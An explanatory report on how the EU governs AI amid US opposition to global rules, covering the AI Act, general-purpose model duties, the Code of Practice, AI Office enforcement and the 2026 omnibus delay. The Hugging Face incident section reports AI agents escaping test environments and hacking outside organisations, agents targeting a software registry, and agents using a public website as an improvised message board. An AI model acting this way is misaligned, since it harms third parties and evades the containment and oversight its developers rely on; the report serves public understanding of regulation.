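# The European Union's AI governance after the US withdrawal

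## What did the United States withdraw from, and what did the EU already have in place?

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The EU published the Act in July 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Some rules govern particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, while others govern the most capable general-purpose models, most of which come from American companies.

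The US government has objected to this kind of regulation since President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris that February. It has spoken against global AI rules many times since and has pressed the EU to loosen its digital laws. "US withdrawal" is common shorthand for several separate decisions, some of which were less of a departure than the term suggests.

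### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris in February 2025, after earlier summits at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul. President Emmanuel Macron hosted it, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-host. India, China, the European Commission (the EU's executive) and over 50 other countries signed the closing statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI, according to Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

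The statement's signatories took on no legal duties and set up no inspectors. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, they list priorities such as narrowing digital divides, tie them to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and say they want AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe". The US therefore declined to endorse a list of principles in Paris, rather than leaving an organisation or escaping an obligation.

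Britain had a different reason for refusing. A government spokesperson said at the time that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Unlike the American objection, this was close to a complaint that the statement was too weak.

Vice President JD Vance gave the American reasons in a speech on 11 February. He said that "excessive regulation" could cripple a young industry, which the Associated Press (2025) described as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. He also said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). It would be won by building, he said, and The Washington Times (2025) quoted his examples of reliable power plants and chip factories. The law firm Mintz, in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit,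 Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), counted four priorities in the speech: making American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and ensuring that AI grows in a way that helps workers.

One of these reasons is an empirical claim, that regulation slows an industry down, and Europeans disagree among themselves about it. Another is a national interest in making American technology the world's standard, which the EU could not satisfy by redrafting its laws.

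The speech was more pointed because the first bans in the AI Act had begun to apply nine days earlier. The Commission used the same summit to announce InvestAI, its plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI.

### What the US did after Paris

In September 2025 the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The General Assembly held the first session of a "global dialogue" on AI governance the next day.

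Kratsios explained the position at more length at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local". He said that policy focused on speculative risks entrenches the leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also argued that centralisation in the name of safety makes tyrannical uses of AI more likely, and cited nuclear power as a technology whose promise went unrealised for decades. Still, he called policy frameworks necessary to earn the public's trust, and said the US prefers rules for specific uses and sectors.

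Taken literally, much of this is not an objection to the AI Act. The EU made the Act for its own market, which is local governance on a large scale, and most of the Act consists of rules for specific uses. The economic argument does apply to the EU. Kratsios warned governments against a regulatory regime that trades their capacity to build for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats". He didn't name anyone, but the EU is the obvious candidate.

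Then the US signed the summit's declaration. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed it, including the US and China. All the G7 countries endorsed it, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) by Brookings, a Washington think tank, so Britain returned as well. Brookings saw the US signature as a possible sign that the administration will accept voluntary cooperation while it rejects binding rules and new international bodies.

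That seems right, though signing committed the United States to almost nothing because the declaration is non-binding. Nolan found that it gives little operational detail and doesn't mention how few countries and companies control the computing power behind advanced AI. The Paris statement was also non-binding. The United States probably signed this time because the Delhi declaration is mostly about spreading AI and its benefits, which suits a government that wants to export American AI.

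Exports are a large part of what Washington offers in place of common rules. Kratsios told the Delhi audience that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology available, and announced new financing and support for countries that buy the American "stack" of chips, cloud services and models. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains and advanced manufacturing whose members already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. At a Pax Silica meeting in Washington in June 2026, under secretary of state Jacob Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity and argued against trying to build every layer of the technology at home, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Some Europeans were already suspicious of this pitch. Nolan reported that Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland had made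 them doubt American partnership. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, argued in Delhi that every government and hospital needs its own access to the "turn-on and turn-off button".

By autumn 2026, AI risk was harder to dismiss. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted his stance even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

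But that same week, after a three-day summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump repeated that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

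The American position shifted during 2026, and the administration now negotiates bilaterally with its main rival about the dangers of AI. But it is no closer to accepting rules that many countries write together, or a body with the authority to enforce them. The administration has also kept the US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which as of March 2026 still convened an international network of such institutes, according to Brookings.

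Opposition to a UN text is not a reliable sign of withdrawal either. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that both the United States and the European Union objected.

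### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act does not depend on any international agreement, so the US refusal to sign such agreements does not affect its legal force. It is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly in all 27 member states, unlike a directive, which works only once each country has passed its own legislation. A developer that sells an AI system or model in the EU has the same duties whether it is based in San Francisco or Paris. The Act can also apply to a foreign company with no sales in the EU if people there use the output of its system. It exempts military, defence and national security uses, so it does not overlap with the American deal with China on military AI.

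The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. The European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) later amended it to add a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Act therefore regulates uses of AI and general-purpose models differently.

Most of the Act covers how AI is used. Its strictest rules ban some practices outright. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A call centre, for instance, may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices. The ninth ban, on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, was added in 2026 and took effect on 2 December.

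High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to meet conditions before selling them. For example, the maker of software that sorts job applicants' CVs will have to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The high-risk category also includes AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. The EU postponed these rules while Washington was threatening tariffs over EU digital laws.

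Transparency duties are much lighter. If a shop answers customers through a chatbot, customers must be able to tell they are talking to a machine. Companies whose tools generate images, audio or text must mark the output as artificial. These rules add no duties for most other AI, such as spam filters.

The rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, by contrast, apply to the model itself, however people use it. The Parliament's briefing gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. Asking ChatGPT for a recipe is not a high-risk use, but OpenAI still has duties for the underlying model. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them.

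| Rules | Apply from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025; ninth ban from 2 December 2026 | National authorities |
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for some older systems that generate content | National authorities |
| High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | National authorities |

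### Who enforces it

Each member state names its own authorities to police AI systems. These authorities can demand documents, order a company to fix a system or take it off the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement is vulnerable because it depends on working authorities in all 27 countries. The European Parliament lists setting up national governance among the problems that led the EU to amend the Act in 2026.

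The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is the only supervisor of GPAI models. National authorities cannot open their own cases against a model's developer. The AI Office can also supervise an AI system when the same company made both the system and the model it runs on, as is usually the case with the big American chatbots. Having one supervisor avoids 27 different readings of the law. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States on the EU's behalf, so the institution that decides whether to open a case against OpenAI, Google or Anthropic also faces American pressure over trade.

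Arguments between Washington and Brussels often conflate the AI Act with two other EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Vance did something similar in Paris, where his complaints about European regulation included the Digital Services Act. The Digital Markets Act stops the largest technology platforms from using their position to squeeze out rivals. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, and the biggest ones to deal with wider risks to society as well. The AI Act covers AI systems and models, so a fine on Apple over its app store or on X over its blue checkmarks is not enforcement of the AI Act.

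### Two meanings of "governing alone"

People who ask whether the EU can govern AI without the United States may be asking whether it can enforce its rules on American companies while their own government objects. The EU already has the legal powers to do this, but it may not use them. They may also be asking whether the EU can set rules that other countries follow, as its past regulations have sometimes done through what scholars call the Brussels effect. No legal power can secure that, because it depends on what foreign companies and governments decide, so the EU could enforce its rules on American companies without other countries following them.

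## What can the EU require of the companies that build the most capable models?

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is among the most capable, the company also has to test it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

For the first year after these duties took effect, the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since August 2026 it has been able to compel them, and by early December it was reportedly close to opening its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic.

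### Duties for every general-purpose model

The developer must write technical documentation on how it built, trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also give a shorter account to businesses that build on the model. A firm that uses a GPT model to sort job applications, for example, can't manage its product's risks unless it knows what the model does badly. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

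The developer needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Publishers and artists can opt out of having their work mined for commercial AI training, and the developer has to detect and respect those opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of its training data, using a template from the AI Office. The summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites but doesn't list every work, so a novelist can't use it to check whether her book was included. In August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had published only sketchy information, or none.

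Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation requirements, unless the model is classed as posing a systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm WSGR therefore advises developers to work out which of their models the AI Office can already police, and to keep a record of their reasoning.

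### Which models pose a "systemic risk"

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it. For an ordinary language model, a standard estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to:

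6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, was about this size. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

A company can estimate how much computation its model will use before it starts training. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and it can argue that its model isn't dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. It may need to, because computation is a rough measure of danger. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less computation. The computation total is supposed to include fine-tuning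 and the production of synthetic training data, but an outsider can't easily check it.

Developers of these models have four extra duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and secure the model and the hardware that holds it. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists risks these developers have to address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation, and AI acting outside human control.

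### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what counts as adequate security. The Code of Practice supplies some of that detail. The AI Office appointed independent experts to write it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Around 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders and campaign groups took part in the drafting. The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

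The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for the technical documentation. In the copyright chapter, companies promise to obey machine-readable opt-outs, to give rights holders somewhere to complain, and not to get around paywalls when they scrape the web. The safety and security chapter is by far the most demanding, and it applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

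A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework for managing risk. It must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept. Its own staff and, normally, outside evaluators then test the model, and the company adds safeguards. If the remaining risk is above its limit, the company shouldn't release the model. If it releases the model, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and keeps monitoring the model afterward.

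Incident reports have deadlines too. The first report is due within five days after the company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Each company sets its own limits, which is the Code's obvious weakness. The AI Office can challenge those limits, but the Code has no common figure for how much help with a biological weapon, for example, is too much.

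The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included about two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which is easily confused with this one, drew over 180 organisations in its first round, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

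Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show another way of meeting the same duties. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The main practical reason to sign is that the AI Office checks signatories against a text both sides already know, while a company outside the Code has to explain its own method and can expect more questions. The Commission also has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

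But a company that signs the Code can still break the law. A company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission instead points companies to the Code as a comparable practical tool. A company that follows the whole Code could therefore still have to defend its safeguards if the AI Office found them inadequate.

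### What the AI Office can do to a company

Before August 2026, EU officials could examine a model only if its developer agreed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It later offered ENISA access.

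The Commission, acting through the AI Office, now has powers that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as designed to escalate. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and obtain the access needed to do so. Article 93 lets it require a company to fix a breach or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market.

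Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion of turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with less than €500 million of turnover, and it can take a larger share of their turnover. A start-up with €100 million in sales could in theory be fined 15% of them. Both limits are maximums, and because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, they are a poor guide to the fine for a first offence.

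A large developer might fear restrictions on its model more than a fine, since it would lose European customers. Those customers would lose a tool they may depend on, so restrictions would also hurt the EU. Even so, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's rogue agents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier raised the possibility and said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously talked about recalls in connection with specific incidents.

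### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, described them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the Office's approach "very cooperative" before August. In the new requests, the Office assumed that companies had used the preceding year to prepare their documentation, appoint a representative and either sign the Code or find another way to comply. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

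Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that she had asked developers whether they could stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. She also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they watch for misuse after release. She didn't name the recipients and said that some developers had not received these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

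These were "simple" requests, the mildest form. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine just for not responding.

The AI Office has also opened three channels for tips. Anyone can file a complaint against a model developer. Businesses that build on a model can report a developer that withholds the documentation it owes them, and people who work with developers can report breaches confidentially. The whistleblower channel may be the most valuable, because the incidents that worry regulators most tend to happen inside companies, before a model has customers who could complain.

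### The Hugging Face incident

The EU's first big test came before its powers over these companies took effect. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Fortune, 2026). The following week, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were two of its models, which had escaped from an internal test. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent one. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, also during testing.

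Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, 高 reported. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission disputed his account, and its officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public. The officials said they would see whether to follow up "more formally", according to Foo.

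If the officials are right, Benifei was wrong about the blog post. His broader worry still applies, though, because the Commission heard about the hack from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion on its own, but the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, observed that almost everything known about the incident came from OpenAI.

Later events suggest that relying on companies to report incidents is risky. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.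 The company also hadn't reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. It may not have broken the law in either case, since the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to count as "serious". OpenAI seems to read the term narrowly.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

A more basic legal problem is that the Act doesn't apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. It does cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) found it unclear how the Act applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and attacks a real company. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP, asked the Commission to clarify as soon as possible how it interprets the law.

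Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the exemption probably puts the hack outside the reporting rules. The Digital SME Alliance disagrees. It argues that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents involving it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, also considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

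The argument about Sol looks strong. It seems wrong to count a model that millions of people can use as unreleased just because its developer was also running an experiment on it. But the regulator would be lucky that a released model was involved. The same hack might have been exempt if it had involved only an unreleased model, and a company's unreleased models are its newest and least understood.

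*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Commission officials have a way around this, which is to look at effects. On their reading, the exemption stops protecting a developer once an escaped agent harms people or companies outside the laboratory. That seems a sensible purpose for the rule, but it isn't the plain meaning of the exemption, and a company facing a fine of several hundred million euros would surely challenge that reading in court.

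On 14 October Virkkunen announced in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office sent them after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. The topics she listed were nearly the same as in August, so it is hard to tell how much of this was new.

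*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked more questions in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no fine and no formal case under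 these rules.

### Forty people

The AI Office's ability to do more than ask questions depends partly on its staff. Just before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to an MEP, saying the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, mostly people with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

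Forty people can read documents and question companies, but they would struggle to repeat every major developer's safety tests each time it releases a model. The developers also understand their own systems far better than outsiders could. The New York Times found in September that tight staffing and budgets had hampered enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German MEP and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

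The Office can hire independent experts for evaluations, so it could do more in a single important case than its headcount suggests. Routine supervision is harder to outsource. In November, campaign groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarised, they also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, starting with how much computation a company used and what its safety tests found.

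## Did American pressure make the EU delay its rules?

American pressure probably didn't cause the delay by itself. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems mainly because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on weren't ready, and European companies had been asking for more time. Washington also wanted looser rules, but most of its threats were about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The EU did not postpone the AI Act duties that fall hardest on American developers. It is harder to tell whether American pressure made the EU more willing to grant the delay.

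### What the EU postponed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. (In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a law that amends several others at once.) It would have started the high-risk rules six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards were available, or in December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council wanted certainty, so they turned those deadlines into fixed starting dates.

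| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk: listed uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |
| GPAI duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
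| AI Office's powers to enforce GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Negotiators expected a deal in late April 2026, but a disagreement over the product rules delayed it, according to Mondaq. The European Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Some accounts wrongly date the adoption to 29 May. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, followed by signature on 8 July and publication on 24 July. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for listed high-risk uses. If it had been delayed another week, the original rules for those uses would have started to apply when hardly anyone was ready for them.

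Besides moving dates, the omnibus eased some requirements for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized companies that make high-risk systems can now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act previously offered only to the smallest firms. Some other relief now extends to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees.

Manufacturers got a narrower definition of "safety component". AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, so fewer products will be classed as high-risk. Machinery makers gained the most, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply to their products directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

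The AI Office gained the power to supervise AI systems that use a model from another company in the same group, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists exceptions where national authorities stay in charge, including policing, border control, courts and banks. Lawmakers also told the Commission to give the Office enough staff and money, but did not name a figure.

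The nudifier ban covers apps sold for undressing people in pictures. It also covers general image generators if users can predictably make such pictures with them and the developer has no adequate safeguards. A developer can comply by, for example, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or realistic images made with the depicted person's consent.

The EU rolled back almost nothing that was already in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, says it rolled back nothing, but the EU did weaken one duty. Since February 2025 companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, and they now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models did not change, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*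 (2026) warned companies not to mistake the omnibus for a broad pause.

### What Washington objected to

The clearest American attack on the AI Act itself came in April 2025, when, Bloomberg reported, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to argue against the draft Code of Practice. The experts later revised the draft, so the letter may have influenced the wording, but it didn't stop the Code or delay the GPAI duties.

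Washington then turned mostly to other laws. In July 2025 Trump and von der Leyen agreed a trade deal at Trump's Turnberry golf resort in Scotland that capped US tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The joint statement committed both sides to tackle "unjustified digital trade barriers" but didn't mention the AI Act. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, later said the agreement contained language on fair treatment for American digital companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The EU continued to fine those companies, so it evidently didn't think this language required it to stop.

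On 5 September 2025, Trump threatened the EU with a Section 301 case (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. Trump made the threat because the EU had fined Google $3.5 billion under ordinary competition law.

In Brussels on 24 November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the EU had to address American concerns about its digital rules before Washington would consider lowering its steel and aluminium tariffs. *Greer, Lutnick optimistic EU will address digital issues* (Fortnam, 2025) reported that both officials were hopeful it would do so. The Commission had proposed the AI omnibus five days before Lutnick spoke.

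In December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Greer's office (USTR) threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several potential targets, including SAP, DHL and Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Of these three, only Mistral mainly builds AI models, but the complaint was about Europe's treatment of American technology companies in general.

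The EU did soften its tone, and by April 2026 it was stressing cooperation with Washington over fines on technology companies (Euronews, 2026). Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said both sides were concerned about what children see online and about fair competition. He also said the Trump administration wasn't interested in reviving the formal council they had once used for such disputes.

Fines resumed in July. On 21 July, US lawmakers urged Trump to open a Section 301 investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the investigation, says 25 members of the House of Representatives signed the request. On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act: €460 million for favouring its own services in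 search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to other, often cheaper, ways to pay (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*).

Greer responded the same day, saying "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he complained about the Digital Markets Act, the fines on Google and a state-backed loan to Airbus. On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation. Superville and Binkley's *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that he predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the EU's penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed". By coincidence, the EU published the AI omnibus that day.

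### Does the investigation cover the AI Act?

Nothing in the announcement suggests that it does. Trump complained about fines on Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and others, and the Commission hasn't fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Greer didn't mention the AI Act either.

But a social media post doesn't define the scope of a trade investigation. USTR normally has to publish a notice, set out which practices it is examining, and take comments before it can decide on tariffs. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reported that USTR had not completed those steps as of 27 July. It thought the case might stay limited to Google or expand to the whole Digital Markets Act or other EU digital rules. It is unclear whether USTR has since formally opened the case. Until it publishes a scope, it could still add the AI Act, and a first GPAI fine on an American company would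 give it a reason to. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* reported that a new investigation would take months and that EU officials hoped to settle the dispute through talks.

The tariffs that Washington proposed in November 2026 also rest on Section 301, but they come from a different case. USTR (2026) opened that case in March, four months before the Google fine, to examine whether China, the EU and other economies have too much manufacturing capacity. It has now ruled against 14 of them and proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (Gaveas, 2026) reported that the Commission rejects the accusation and wants Washington to respect the 15% ceiling in the Turnberry deal. These tariffs are not about AI, and neither are those that the White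 House announced on 23 July against more than 60 countries for allegedly failing to keep out goods made with forced labour.

### Why the high-risk rules weren't ready

The high-risk rules are written in general terms. For example, they require an appropriate level of accuracy without specifying what that level is. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such requirements into tests that an engineer can run.

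The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August. Without standards, a company could hire lawyers and guess how to comply, then find out a year later that it had to redo the work. A large company can probably absorb that cost more easily than a start-up.

The member states were late as well. They were supposed to notify the Commission of a single contact point for AI supervision by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to figures from Parliament's think tank cited by 高. If the high-risk rules had started on time, companies in many countries would have faced obligations without a working authority to answer questions or enforce the rules. The omnibus also gives countries another year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes for testing AI under official supervision.

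In the regulation's preamble, lawmakers gave their official reasons for the delay: standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The preamble is not a neutral source, but outside evidence supports its account of the standards and authorities. Citing the late guidance and authorities was also in effect an admission of fault, because the Commission was responsible for the guidance and the member states for the authorities.

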